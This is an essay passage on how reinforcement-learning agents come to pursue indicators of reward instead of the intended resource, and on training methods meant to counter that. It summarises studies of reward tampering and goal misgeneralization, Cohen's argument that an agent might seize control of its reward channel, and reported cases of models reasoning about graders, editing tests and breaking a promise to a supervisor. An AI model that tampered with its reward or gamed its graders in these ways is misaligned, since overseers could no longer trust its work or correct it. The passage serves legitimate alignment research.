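With a penalty of 0.1 per press, agents in 7 of the 20 runs still pressed the button at least once per episode on average, although all of them solved the maze. A penalty can therefore restore performance on the task without eliminating the behaviour it was meant to discourage. Metoyer's agents also incurred the penalty as soon as they pressed, whereas a credit agent faces the consequences of an edit only when it next tries to spend.

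### Drives that later training does not reach

Training can correct the agent only while it keeps making the mistake. After a few refused jobs, the credit agent might edit its counter in one episode out of 100,000 instead of one in 100. The next 10,000 episodes would then contain 0.1 edits on average. The agent could keep its drive for the counter and have a habit of not editing that one file. If it later became able to raise the counter in another way, the habit might not stop it.

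Mallen and Shlegeris describe a similar case, in which an agent is caught cheating early in training and never tries a subtler version that would have gotten more reward. They accept that their model will not help much in predicting motives if motives depend this heavily on the order of events.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of one shape and colour in a maze, then trained most of them again with a different object. In the tests, each agent chose between two objects, in 276 different pairings. Agents trained on two goals still favoured features of the first, even when the second did not share them. The second round of training contained only the new object, so the agents never had to choose between the two objects and had no occasion to unlearn the first goal.

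Early goals also affected what the agents learned later. When the new object shared a feature with the old one, such as its colour, agents came to value the new object's other feature much less than they otherwise would have. This resembles blocking. A credit agent that already values the counter might learn little about other signs of its allocation, as long as the counter still predicts reward.

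Agents can also settle into a strategy before they have tried a better one. Çağatan and Zhao trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on their small grid games. The models were competent enough from the start to find a strategy that earned reward, and they kept using it. Prompts that encouraged exploration did not solve this, nor did larger models or an added reward for varied behaviour.

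When Beigi and colleagues switched to a reward based on the complete tests, the coding models largely stopped exploiting the loopholes, but questioning showed that they could still work out what the incomplete tests would accept. The models quickly started cheating again once the old reward returned. The apparent correction had left their knowledge of the loopholes intact, but this doesn't show that a drive survived.

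The proof by Barzdukas and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite, since it implies that the policy with the highest reward always prevails eventually. However, it assumes that every update uses each policy's exact average reward, however rare the policy is. Real training estimates these averages from a limited number of attempts, and it provides no information about the reward for actions the agent never tries.

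## Training with episodes in which indicator and resource disagree

An agent learns little in training about actions it never tries, but engineers can build episodes in which it has to try them. In a *decoupled episode*, engineers make the indicator and the resource disagree, for example by setting the credit agent's counter to 100 while its allocation is 0. The reward can then favour one drive over the other. A small share of such episodes can be enough if they contain the right disagreements and the code rewards them correctly.

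### Four situations and four drives

In the simplest version, the counter is high or low, the allocation is full or empty, and the code gives a reward of 1 for a full allocation and 0 for an empty one.

| | Allocation full | Allocation empty |
|---|---|---|
| Counter high | matched, reward 1 | decoupled, reward 0 |
| Counter low | decoupled, reward 1 | matched, reward 0 |

Matched training fills in only the two diagonal cells, where the counter is right. The other two cells can be filled in four ways, each corresponding to a drive that fits matched training perfectly.

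| What the agent wants | Value of a high counter with an empty allocation | Value of a low counter with a full allocation |
|---|---|---|
| a high counter | 1 | 0 |
| a full allocation | 0 | 1 |
| both together | 0 | 0 |
| either one | 1 | 1 |

An engineer worried about tampering might use only episodes with a high counter and an empty allocation. These earn no reward, which counts against a drive for a high counter and against a drive for either a high counter or a full allocation. But an agent that wants both together would do well in all of these episodes, and it might later waste effort on a counter that reads too low, even with plenty of credits to spend. Episodes with a low counter and a full allocation rule out the drive for both, but on their own they leave the drive for either one, which a faked reading would satisfy. Training needs both kinds of episode to single out the drive for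 the allocation.

A drive can also attach partly to the counter and partly to the allocation, and a single kind of choice may not reveal this. An agent that gives the counter a weight of 0.3 and the allocation a weight of 0.7 will choose 50 real credits over 50 false ones. But it will choose 200 false credits over 50 real ones, because 0.3 × 200 is 60 and 0.7 × 50 is 35. Engineers therefore need to vary the size of the disagreement as well as its direction.

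Other cues can still match the allocation after training separates the counter from it. If a green banner also appears whenever the allocation is full, the counter, banner and allocation have eight possible combinations. Matched training covers two of them and leaves 2⁶ = 64 ways to value the other six. Separating only the counter would leave the banner and the allocation together, so the agent could still learn to want the banner.

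A model by Brown and Young shows how a decoupled choice shifts a drive. They describe a maze agent's preference for an object as the sum of the values it attaches to the object's features, such as its colour and shape. Training on a red cross alone strengthens "red" and "cross" together. For some of their 298 agents, they also put a distractor in the maze, an object that earned nothing. Say the distractor is a red ring, and the agent reaches the cross 50% of the time, the ring 40% and neither 10%. If all features are equally easy to learn, training changes their values in these proportions:

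- cross: 1 − 0.5 = +0.5
- ring: −0.4
- red: 1 − 0.5 − 0.4 = +0.1

The feature that distinguishes the goal gains five times as much as the feature that both objects share. Brown and Young fitted their full model, which allows some features to be easier to learn than others, only to agents trained without distractors. It also predicted the preferences of agents trained with distractors. The agents were small image networks, each trained once, but the arithmetic suggests that the credit agent's training episodes should offer false credits alongside real ones, so that choosing the false ones lowers its reward.

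### Faking, delaying, blurring or hiding the counter

Engineers can make the counter wrong in several ways, some of which don't lead the two drives to produce different behavior. For example, a counter that lags one step behind the allocation reads too low after each payment and too high after each purchase, so both kinds of disagreement occur in every episode. But the two drives still lead to the same work except at the very end of an episode.

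Adding random noise to the counter has the same weakness. If the counter is off by up to five credits and the agent cannot influence the error, the action that raises the allocation most also raises the counter most on average.

Hiding the counter forces the agent to rely on other cues, and blacking out the scoreboard similarly helped the Sonic agents in new levels. However, the agent never encounters a high reading that is worth nothing, so if it had already learned to pursue high readings, it could do so again when the counter returned.

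Faking the counter's reading gives engineers the most control, since they can choose the direction, size and timing of each error. It is most useful when the agent can raise the counter without raising the allocation, for instance by editing a file. An agent that only starts with a false reading may never have to choose between raising the counter and raising the allocation.

False readings in half the episodes also give an agent good reason to ignore the counter, although a correct counter would help it plan. Engineers would therefore prefer to use as few decoupled episodes as they can.

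### How often they have to disagree

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents that differed in how often the coin was placed at random instead of at the right-hand end of the level. Randomizing the coin's position in 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agents ran past it in the test, and randomizing it in more levels helped further. The researchers counted deaths and stuck agents separately, so the improvement does not just reflect better play.

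The researchers also calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it. Even the agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it somewhat less often. Their training may therefore have given the coin a little influence on the policy, which training on randomized levels could then strengthen.

In the cheese maze, by contrast, agents relied on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region around the corner. The disagreements were frequent but small. An agent that heads for the corner when the cheese is three squares away has almost reached it, and loses little by searching from there. The effect of disagreements on training seems to depend on how often the agent meets one multiplied by how much reward it loses each time.

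Abdel Sadek and colleagues scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that training finds a policy whose average return is within a tolerance ε of the best possible. In their first theorem, they prove that if the share α of distinguishing levels is no larger than ε, some policy within the tolerance pursues the proxy in every level.

If 0.5% of training levels are distinguishing and the tolerance is 1%, a proxy-seeking policy still counts as near-optimal. It loses nothing in the other 99.5% of levels, where pursuing the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal, and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most 0.005. The mix of levels may change after training. If 90% of them are then distinguishing and the policy loses more than 0.8 in each, its average loss exceeds 0.72.

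Doubling or quadrupling the share of distinguishing levels may not rule out a proxy-seeking policy if the policy loses little in each one. At a share of 2%, a policy that loses everything in those levels has an average loss of 0.02, which is outside the tolerance. A policy that loses only 0.3 in each has an average loss of 0.006, which is within it. The theorem proves only that a proxy-seeking policy can stay within the tolerance. Whether training will produce one depends on the inductive biases of the network and the training method.

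Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three kinds of maze and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. The first maze was their version of Keys and Chests. In the second, a mouse looked for cheese that usually lay in the top left corner. In the third, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and the distinguishing levels separated the two. The dish resembles an indicator, as it is a visible object that normally shows where the reward is.

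| Environment | Proxy | Distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | reach the corner | about 10% |
| Keys and Chests | collect keys | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | reach the dish | about 1% |

Below these shares, the agents pursued the proxy in distinguishing levels. The share needed also depended on how prominent the proxy was. The network received the maze as a stack of grids, six marking the dish and one marking the cheese. When the researchers marked the dish in only one grid, ordinary training became fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. Likewise, an agent might need more decoupled episodes to learn not to pursue a credit counter that appears in six places on the screen than one that appears once.

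Longer training helped a little. When 0.1% of the dish maze levels were distinguishing levels, continuing ordinary training past the usual 200 million steps gradually corrected the agent. With smaller shares, the agent still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than agents trained with most of the methods described next did after 200 million.

Language models can also respond when only a small share of training examples contain a disagreement. In the charter experiment by Baines and colleagues, changing 2% of the examples was enough to overturn a model's preference. But that experiment used imitation training, where every example states the right choice and the model does not have to find it by trial and error.

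### Searching for levels with high regret

Engineers can also have a program search for the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return, instead of making all disagreements more frequent. The *regret* of a policy in a level is the highest return any policy could get there minus the return this policy gets. *Minimax regret* training tries to find the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible. It trains the agent against a second program, the *adversary*, which selects levels with high regret.

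Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two such methods. One, prioritized level replay (PLR), keeps a store of 4,096 levels. In some rounds it generates new levels, runs the agent in them without training it, and stores those where the agent's estimated regret is highest. In other rounds it trains the agent on stored levels and updates their regret estimates.

If 1,000 new levels include 5 in which the counter is wrong, an agent that pursues the counter might have a regret of 0.05 in the ordinary levels and 0.9 in those five. The program needs no label identifying the counter as the proxy to put those five at the top of the store, and the agent then trains on them far more often than it would by chance. Once the agent has learned to pursue the allocation, its regret in those levels falls and other levels take their place.

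ACCEL, the other method, also makes random changes to levels the agent has just trained on and keeps the changed versions with high regret. It can turn one useful level into many similar ones, while PLR gets another only when the generator produces one.

The adversary has to select levels for high regret because low return can also mean that a level is unsolvable. If walls surround the cheese, no agent can reach it, so return and regret are both zero. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues had the adversary minimise return instead, unsolvable levels made up about 80% of the levels it stored for most training mixtures, compared with about 18% of ordinary generated levels. The agents failed to learn even the ordinary task.

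Their second theorem shows why minimizing worst-case regret helps. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible, its average return is within ε of the best possible on every mixture of levels. This is because a policy that acts optimally in every level has no regret, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is at most ε therefore has an average regret of at most ε on any mixture, including one made up entirely of distinguishing levels. With a tolerance of 1%, the loss after training is at most 0.01, whereas the first theorem allowed a loss of more than 0.72.

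The guarantee covers only levels the adversary could choose, and it weakens if the adversary is imperfect. An adversary that always comes within 0.05 of the highest regret raises the maximum loss from 0.01 to 0.06. The theorem also assumes the agent can see everything relevant about the level.

A credit agent that sees only its counter does not meet that last condition. When the counter shows 100, it can start a job at once or earn more credits first. Starting at once yields 1 if the credits are real and 0 if they are not, and earning more first yields 0.8 in both cases. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret starts at once 20% of the time, which gives a regret of 0.16 whether or not the credits are real. More training cannot reduce that worst-case regret. A decoupled episode is therefore more useful if it contains some evidence of the fault, such as a refused job, before the agent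 has to choose.

Both methods usually found distinguishing levels and trained the agent on them disproportionately often. In the corner maze, all versions succeeded with 1% distinguishing levels, while ordinary training needed about 10%. ACCEL did best when it could compute regret exactly. In that case, it produced robust agents in all three environments even when only 0.001% of the levels were distinguishing.

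These versions of ACCEL could change walls and positions but not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues removed this restriction, ACCEL prevented the problem even when the generator never produced a distinguishing level. Applying this method to the credit agent would require an editor that can change the counter and the allocation separately.

### When the regret estimate is wrong

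Computing regret exactly requires the best possible return, which engineers seldom know. For Keys and Chests, Abdel Sadek and colleagues had a program compare 21,600 orders of collecting keys and opening chests in each level. As a more realistic alternative, they estimated regret as the highest return the agent had achieved in the level minus its current average return.

With this estimate, ACCEL did worse in Keys and Chests than ordinary training. Levels with ten keys and three chests gave the agent few chances to earn a high return by luck. If the best possible return is 2.8, the agent's highest return so far is 1.9 and its average is 1.8, the true regret is 1.0 but the estimate is only 0.1. The adversary then discards the levels that would correct the agent. ACCEL seems to have made this worse by multiplying levels, since it filled the store with variants of levels that would not. A strong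 proxy goal can go undetected in this way, because the estimate doesn't include the higher return from behaviour the agent never tries.

In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) studied mazes in which a locked door only occasionally blocks the way to the goal, so levels that require a key are rare and hard. Their estimate of regret compares what the agent got with the best outcome its value function predicted along the way. It identified difficult levels better than earlier estimates did, and improved the methods that used it.

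The regret estimate was designed to find hard levels rather than proxy goals, and for the credit agent it would probably detect only one kind of disagreement. Suppose the value function rises with the counter. When the counter is high and the allocation is empty, the value function predicts a lot of reward but the agent gets little, so the estimated regret is high. When the counter is low and the allocation is full, the predicted reward is low, and the agent gets little because it sees no credits to spend. The estimated regret is close to zero, even though the agent could have finished many jobs. Engineers who relied on this estimate could end up with an agent that seeks both a high counter and a full allocation.

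Mead and colleagues also set a level's score to zero if the agent has never solved it, to exclude unsolvable levels. A level in which pursuing the counter always fails would count as unsolvable under this rule.

Another approach selects levels that the agent sometimes solves, which avoids estimating the best return. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) does this with a score called learnability. A common formula is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's success rate. A matched level that the agent always solves scores 0, and a decoupled level that it solves 10% of the time scores 0.09, so training would favour the decoupled level. But a decoupled level that the agent never solves also scores 0. According to Abdel Sadek and colleagues, nobody had yet studied whether selecting for learnability prevents goal misgeneralization.

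*From Trainee to Trainer* (2026) also applies the idea to language models. The model in training reads its latest test results and proposes settings for a generator that produces its next training tasks. This could increase the number of decoupled tasks without anyone estimating regret, but only if the test results reveal the problem. If the counter is right in every test task, the results will show no weakness in an agent that pursues the counter.

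### Asking an expert

Sometimes engineers cannot build any level in which the indicator and the resource differ, perhaps because they don't know how the display might fail. The agent could then ask for help when something looks unfamiliar. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tried this with a CoinRun agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end. An expert agent, trained with the coin in random places, chose the next move whenever the first agent asked for help.

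They first let the agent ask when it was unsure which action to take. This helped, but the agent asked mostly at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it came across the coin in an unusual place. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, probably because some requests came early enough to be useful. A program that checked for unusual images, or for unusual activity inside the network, did about as well as random asking.

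To find out how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained controllers on the test levels themselves to decide when to ask. One controller received the raw image and asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. Another received only the agent's internal representation of the image. It asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it was not (13.4%), and seemed to rely on ledges. Both controllers did very well, since many coins lay on ledges, but only the one with the raw image responded to the coin.

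These results suggest that the agent's network kept too little information about the coin for its internal state to show that the coin was out of place. A small credit agent that had learned to pursue the counter might also represent nothing about its allocation, and in that case it would not ask for help until the scheduler had refused a job. A language model that already has concepts of both the counter and the allocation might notice a wrong balance sooner. Asking for help also does not change the agent's drive unless the engineers train the agent on the expert's answers.

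In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this problem across several environments. The agent trains without contact with the expert, then has to decide in changed environments when to hand control to the expert.

An expert can become a misleading cue. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes an agent that had to visit several places in the right order and learned to do so by following a partner that knew the order. In the test, the partner visited the places in the worst possible order, and the agent kept following it and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. The agent received its past rewards as an input, so it had evidence that it was going to the wrong places. But it had not learned to act on that evidence, because training had only ever paired it with a reliable partner.

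### Training several answers that disagree

Engineers may also have examples in which the counter and the allocation disagree, but not know which choice to reward. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents a method that uses such unlabelled examples to train classifiers. The network has a shared body and two or more outputs, called heads. Training pushes every head to give the right answers on the labelled data, and pushes the heads towards statistically independent answers on the unlabelled examples. A person then labels a few examples on which the heads disagree, and keeps the head that gets them right.

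Lee and colleagues first tried this on points in a plane. The labelled points lay in two opposite quadrants, like the two matched cells of the counter table, and the unlabelled points lay in all four. Two heads gave similar answers at first, then diverged as each came to rely on a different feature. A version with 20 heads covered the range of straight dividing lines that fitted the labelled points.

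Independence matters because two heads can give opposite answers on every unlabelled example and still use the same feature. If the four cells of the counter table are equally common, a head that follows the counter and a head that follows the allocation are independent. A head for "both" and a head for "either" are not independent, because "either" is true whenever "both" is. The method would therefore tend to find the counter and allocation drives, which matter most here.

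The method also worked on images in which two cues always agreed during training. Lee and colleagues trained it on photographs in which waterbirds always had water behind them and landbirds always had land. They then measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that was hardest for the classifier. Their method reached 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for two networks trained independently. In tasks of this kind, their method with 4 labels beat two fine-tuning methods that used 128.

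They also repeated the experiment by Shah and colleagues in which a handwritten digit and a photograph of a vehicle always indicated the same answer during training. When the two indicated different answers, ordinary training and two methods designed to resist misleading cues did no better than guessing, while the new method exceeded 75%. A map of what influenced its two heads on one training image showed that one relied on the digit and the other on the photograph. Someone who knew which cue was intended could pick the right head without further labels.

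Engineers could apply the idea to the credit agent by collecting screens on which the counter and the job messages disagree, training two value functions that must differ on those screens, and rewarding a few decoupled choices to select one of the functions. The experiments do not show whether this would work for an agent, whose actions also determine which screens it sees. The method also needs examples in which the cues disagree, although the examples need not be labelled.

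### Wrong rewards in the decoupled episodes

A decoupled episode reinforces whatever behaviour its reward favours. If the reward code reads the counter, an episode with a counter of 100 and an allocation of 0 strengthens the drive the engineers wanted to remove. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in distinguishing levels, but note that reward functions may be wrong in these unusual cases. Code tested only while the counter was right could easily contain such an error.

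Occasional errors matter less in ordinary training. Suppose the agent earns 1 for choosing the allocation in a correctly rewarded decoupled episode and 1 for choosing the counter in a faulty one, and cannot tell the two kinds of episode apart. If a fraction *q* of the episodes is faulty, choosing the allocation earns 1 − *q* on average and choosing the counter earns *q*. Training favours the allocation as long as fewer than half of the episodes are faulty.

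Regret-based search could make the same errors much more harmful. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 decoupled levels reward the counter by mistake. An agent that has learned to pursue the allocation has no regret in the other 990 and high regret in those 10, so the adversary would select the faulty levels repeatedly. Engineers using this kind of search should inspect the levels with the highest regret, since the fault may be in the reward code rather than the agent.

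Even correct rewards leave some ambiguity. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that an agent trained on a fallible evaluator's feedback may learn to simulate the evaluator instead of being honest, even if every evaluation during training was correct.

### Episodes the agent can recognize

The agent may also learn to act differently only in the decoupled episodes. If the engineers always fake the counter by setting it to exactly 100, and it never shows 100 otherwise, the agent could learn to pursue the allocation when the counter shows 100 and to pursue the counter the rest of the time. This policy would earn full reward in every training episode, because the counter would show 100 in exactly the episodes where it disagrees with the allocation.

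Language models can learn such conditions without anyone intending it. Dubiński and colleagues also fine-tuned models on insecure code, then tried to repair them by training them on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The models could then pass the standard tests, but they still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the coding tasks on which they had learned to misbehave.

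Decoupled episodes could fail in the same way if they look different from the agent's normal work. Engineers can make this less likely by using the same screens, accounts and jobs in both kinds of episode. Any number that appears in a faked reading should also appear in correct ones.

In some episodes the agent will still be able to see that the indicator and the resource disagree, and it should respond to this. But it may learn to respond only to the kinds of fault it has met, such as a frozen display, and not to others, such as a counter it has edited itself. Engineers can check for this by leaving one kind of fault out of training and using it only for testing. If agents trained with several random seeds still choose real credits over a higher reading when they meet the new fault, the training has probably changed more than their response to familiar faults.

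## Why the reward signal itself stays ambiguous

To reward real credits rather than a high counter, the training code must measure the agent's credits some other way. That measurement has to match the allocation in every episode, including the decoupled ones, or the code would reward the wrong choices. Decoupled training can therefore remove a drive for the counter without settling whether the agent wants the allocation or a high reading on this other measurement.

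### From the counter to the reward number

Suppose the scheduler logs every change in the allocation on its server, and the reward code reads the log. If the engineers fake only the counter, the log still matches the allocation. They can fake the log too in some episodes, but then the reward has to come from another source, such as an audit in which a program submits small test jobs until the scheduler refuses one. The audit then matches the allocation in every episode. If the engineers build an episode by hand, they can make the audit wrong too, because the reward can come from their set-up file, which records which actions add real credits. The set-up file then always matches the allocation.

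| What the engineers falsify | Where the correct reward has to come from | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| screen counter | server log | very little |
| server log | audit with test jobs | credits and computing time; the audit also changes the allocation it measures |
| audit result | the engineers' set-up file | manual work, and only faults the engineers thought of |
| reward number | nowhere | the code trains the wrong behaviour |

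The chain ends at the reward number. However an episode is designed, a policy that maximises this number earns the highest return, because the return consists of these numbers. Training can penalise a drive for any earlier reading in the chain, but not a drive for the reward number itself.

A stored copy of the number is easier to separate. An agent that edited the copy instead of working would lose reward, as with the log file in Mallen and Shlegeris's example. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) draws a related distinction between tampering with the reward function and tampering with its inputs. Rewriting the code that counts credits would tamper with the function, and forging a server log entry would tamper with an input.

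Because audits are expensive, engineers may prefer to read the log in most episodes and audit only a few. Suppose a forged log entry adds 50 points of reward and audits catch 1% of forgeries. A penalty of more than 4,950 points would then make forgery lower the average reward. But GRPO largely cancels out the size of the penalty, as it does the size of a false gain in the counter. In a group of otherwise equal attempts, training discourages a caught forgery only as strongly as it reinforces an unnoticed one, so forgery becomes less likely only if audits catch more than half of forgeries.

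### The box and the camera

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an idealised agent that has to infer its goal from what it observes. When people send a high reward because something in the world satisfies them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them. According to Cohen and colleagues, "no observation can refute that".

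Michael Cohen explained their thought experiment on the podcast Hear This Idea, in the episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera films the display, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Since the box is always right, a badly chosen measure cannot be the cause of what follows.

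Two hypotheses explain all the rewards the agent has received. The far hypothesis, which Cohen calls distal, is that the reward equals the number on the box. The near, or proximal, hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera records. The agent can test them by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.4, the far hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.4 and the near one predicts 1, which is the reward the agent receives.

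The test could not have favoured the far hypothesis, because the box affects the reward only through the camera. This makes the box a harder case than the counter and the allocation. When the counter and the allocation differed, the engineers could choose which to reward, and training would follow their choice.

One of the podcast's hosts suggested that the trainers could hold up the paper themselves and tell the agent that this reward doesn't count. Cohen replied that the near hypothesis could accommodate the correction by adding an exception. If the trainers press a button to mark such rewards, the hypothesis becomes "the reward is what the camera sees, unless somebody has pressed the button". The exception makes the near hypothesis longer and leaves the far one unchanged, so a description-length prior would give the far one more relative weight than before. Cohen thought it worth studying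 whether enough such corrections could keep an agent from taking the near hypothesis seriously.

### What the argument assumes

The agent reaches the near hypothesis only under certain conditions. Cohen assumes that an advanced agent comes up with explanations for its reward at least as well as people do. His example is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to guess early on what earns reward in each new game and test those guesses.

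Cohen also assumes that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty, so it seeks information when the benefits outweigh the downsides. He expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce such agents, although he has designed an agent that violates this assumption.

For the reward signal to stay ambiguous, the agent also must not start out almost certain of the far hypothesis. A chess program probably would, because "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than "I am on a planet where a computer simulates a chess game, and I get reward when the computer registers a win". But an agent that already models cameras and computers in detail needs little extra to represent the near hypothesis, so the gap in simplicity should shrink as agents take on broader tasks.

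Finally, experiments have to be cheap. Say the near hypothesis has probability *p*, controlling the camera's view would add *G* to the reward at each of *T* future steps, and the test costs *C*. The test is worthwhile if

*p* × *G* × *T* > *C*.

With *p* = 0.01, *G* = 0.5 and *C* = 1, the agent has to care about more than 200 future steps before it interferes with the camera. If it cares about only the next five, the expected gain is 0.025, which is less than *C*, so it leaves the camera alone. If *p* is one in a billion, it would have to care about more than two billion steps. A short horizon offers some protection, but Cohen warns that an agent limited to the next hour might break the clock that ends the hour.

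Two further assumptions lead from the near hypothesis to disaster. One is that the agent has some way to gain lasting control over its reward, which Cohen thinks would mean taking over the world, since people would otherwise switch it off. The other is that a more advanced agent can beat a less advanced one if winning is possible. Both affect how dangerous the agent is, but not what it wants. For example, an agent that can only display text to an operator sealed in a room with it might have no way to take control, even if it wanted to.

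The argument applies most directly to an agent that uses a learned model of the world to choose the actions it predicts will earn the most reward. The policy in Keys and Chests only turned an image into a move. Cohen responds that general-purpose agents will have to work out new goals as they act, using some observation they treat as information about the goal. For a game-playing agent, this could be the score. For an assistant, it could be a user saying "perfect, that's great". The agent could interfere with that observation.

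But an agent can accept the near hypothesis without wanting reward. An assistant could know that praise raises its reward and still treat forged praise as misleading evidence about what the user wants. Cohen thinks an agent would need an enormous inductive bias to settle on a goal other than reward. He may underestimate how readily training produces such goals, because the agents in Keys and Chests and CoinRun learned to pursue keys and to move right, respectively, and as far as anyone could tell, they never represented reward.

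### Whether agents come to want reward

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training usually produces agents whose primary goal isn't reward. Turner counts an agent as a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers the reward when it can have either the reward or the completed task, but not both.

In one of Turner's examples, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever led it to do so, such as recognising trash and grabbing it. Suppose the robot later learns that the button changes its network. Training has never strengthened any thoughts about the button, so the robot has no reason to press it. It also has a reason not to, because pressing the button would train it to press buttons, and it would then put away less trash.

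In reply to the common objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in every level, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, training can never penalise a drive for the reward number in the credit agent, but if the code measures the allocation correctly, it doesn't penalise a drive for the allocation either, so neither drive has an advantage.

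Turner's essay covers methods like the one that trained the key-collecting agent, and it assumes that the robot has not pressed the button during training. If the robot pressed the button by chance, training would strengthen its tendency to do so. Turner therefore recommends keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee how pressing it would affect the agent itself.

The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites an objection by the writer gwern that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimize for reward. People disagree partly because they have different agents in mind. A program that searches for the action with the highest predicted reward uses reward to decide, whereas a network that reacts to a screen may not represent reward.

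Language models fall between these cases. The robot began with no thoughts about reward that training could strengthen, but a language model has already been trained on text about reinforcement learning, hidden tests and graders. Turner had not analysed pretrained models when writing the 2022 essay, and has since said that what they learn from such text makes reward-seeking more likely than the essay suggested. Turner still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce an agent that mainly wants its reward signal.

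### Models that reason about their graders

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied o3 during reinforcement learning to improve its capabilities, before any safety training. The model increasingly reasoned about how someone might score or monitor its work, even when the task did not mention this. On an impossible coding task, for example, it considered whether hidden tests would detect its workaround. In a test that gave it an incentive to falsify a log, such reasoning became more common although total reasoning stayed about the same. The model also searched its environment for a grader more often.

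Safety training did not reliably remove this reasoning. Between the late checkpoint and the released model, its frequency fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of attempts at the impossible coding task. It rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in a test where a high score would lead to restrictions on the model. In the log test it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, but the researchers could not yet tell whether the model had stopped reasoning this way or only stopped writing it down.

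A model can write about its grader without acting on what it writes. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about the grader and observed whether the models behaved differently. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards one coding style and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents with the two styles swapped. If both copies adopt the style they believe the grader rewards, the model favours what the grader rewards over what users prefer.

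The researchers had to contrast the grader's preference with someone else's because, in early trials where they changed only one party's preference at a time, models often inferred that the other parties wanted the same. They tested the contrastive version on models trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified the right party, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on average in three of four tests.

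Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training. The tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the tendency grew only because later checkpoints were better at using the documents.

They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could then finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

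| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| early | 40% | 24% |
| late | 87% | 9% |

In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. A fixed habit of finishing tasks would not produce such a large difference at the late checkpoint, because the two copies faced the same task and differed only in the documents they were trained on. But the evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks, and training on the documents may have had other effects.

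Learning to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks that they could pass by editing the tests. After this training, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, up from 33 in the original model, and 15 for Kimi K2.5, up from 2.

Models can also take account of the grader without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8 showed signs of this in the network's activity, although neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed the representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. According to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of Anthropic's report on Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the rate was about 24% in coding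 environments where the grader was easy to exploit, and this awareness affected how the model presented its work, not the code itself.

These findings support Turner's account of how reward works, since training seems to have strengthened thoughts about graders that pretraining had made available. They weaken the expectation that such thoughts will stay unimportant. They also make it hard to argue that the near hypothesis is too complicated for a language model to consider, at least in coding tasks, where models already write about hidden tests.

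However, Cohen's argument concerns an agent that intervenes in the delivery of its reward, while the o3 checkpoints mostly did what they thought the grader would approve of. Højmark and colleagues did not make them choose between the grader's approval and a high reward number without it. Their method also can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its network. Both kinds could be what Redwood Research calls fitness-seekers.

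### Several measurements at once

Engineers can narrow down what the agent might want by using several measurements, such as the server log, the audit and a separate billing record. In each decoupled episode they falsify one of the three, and the code bases the reward on the two that agree. An agent with a drive for any single reading loses reward whenever that reading is false. The remaining candidates for what the agent wants include the allocation, the reward number and whatever most of the readings show.

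More accurate measurement does not separate these candidates. If each of the three readings is wrong in 1% of ordinary episodes, independently of the others, at least two are wrong in about 0.03% of episodes. In those episodes, the code may reward the agent for following the false majority. The errors also stop being independent if the agent gains administrator access and can change all three readings at once.

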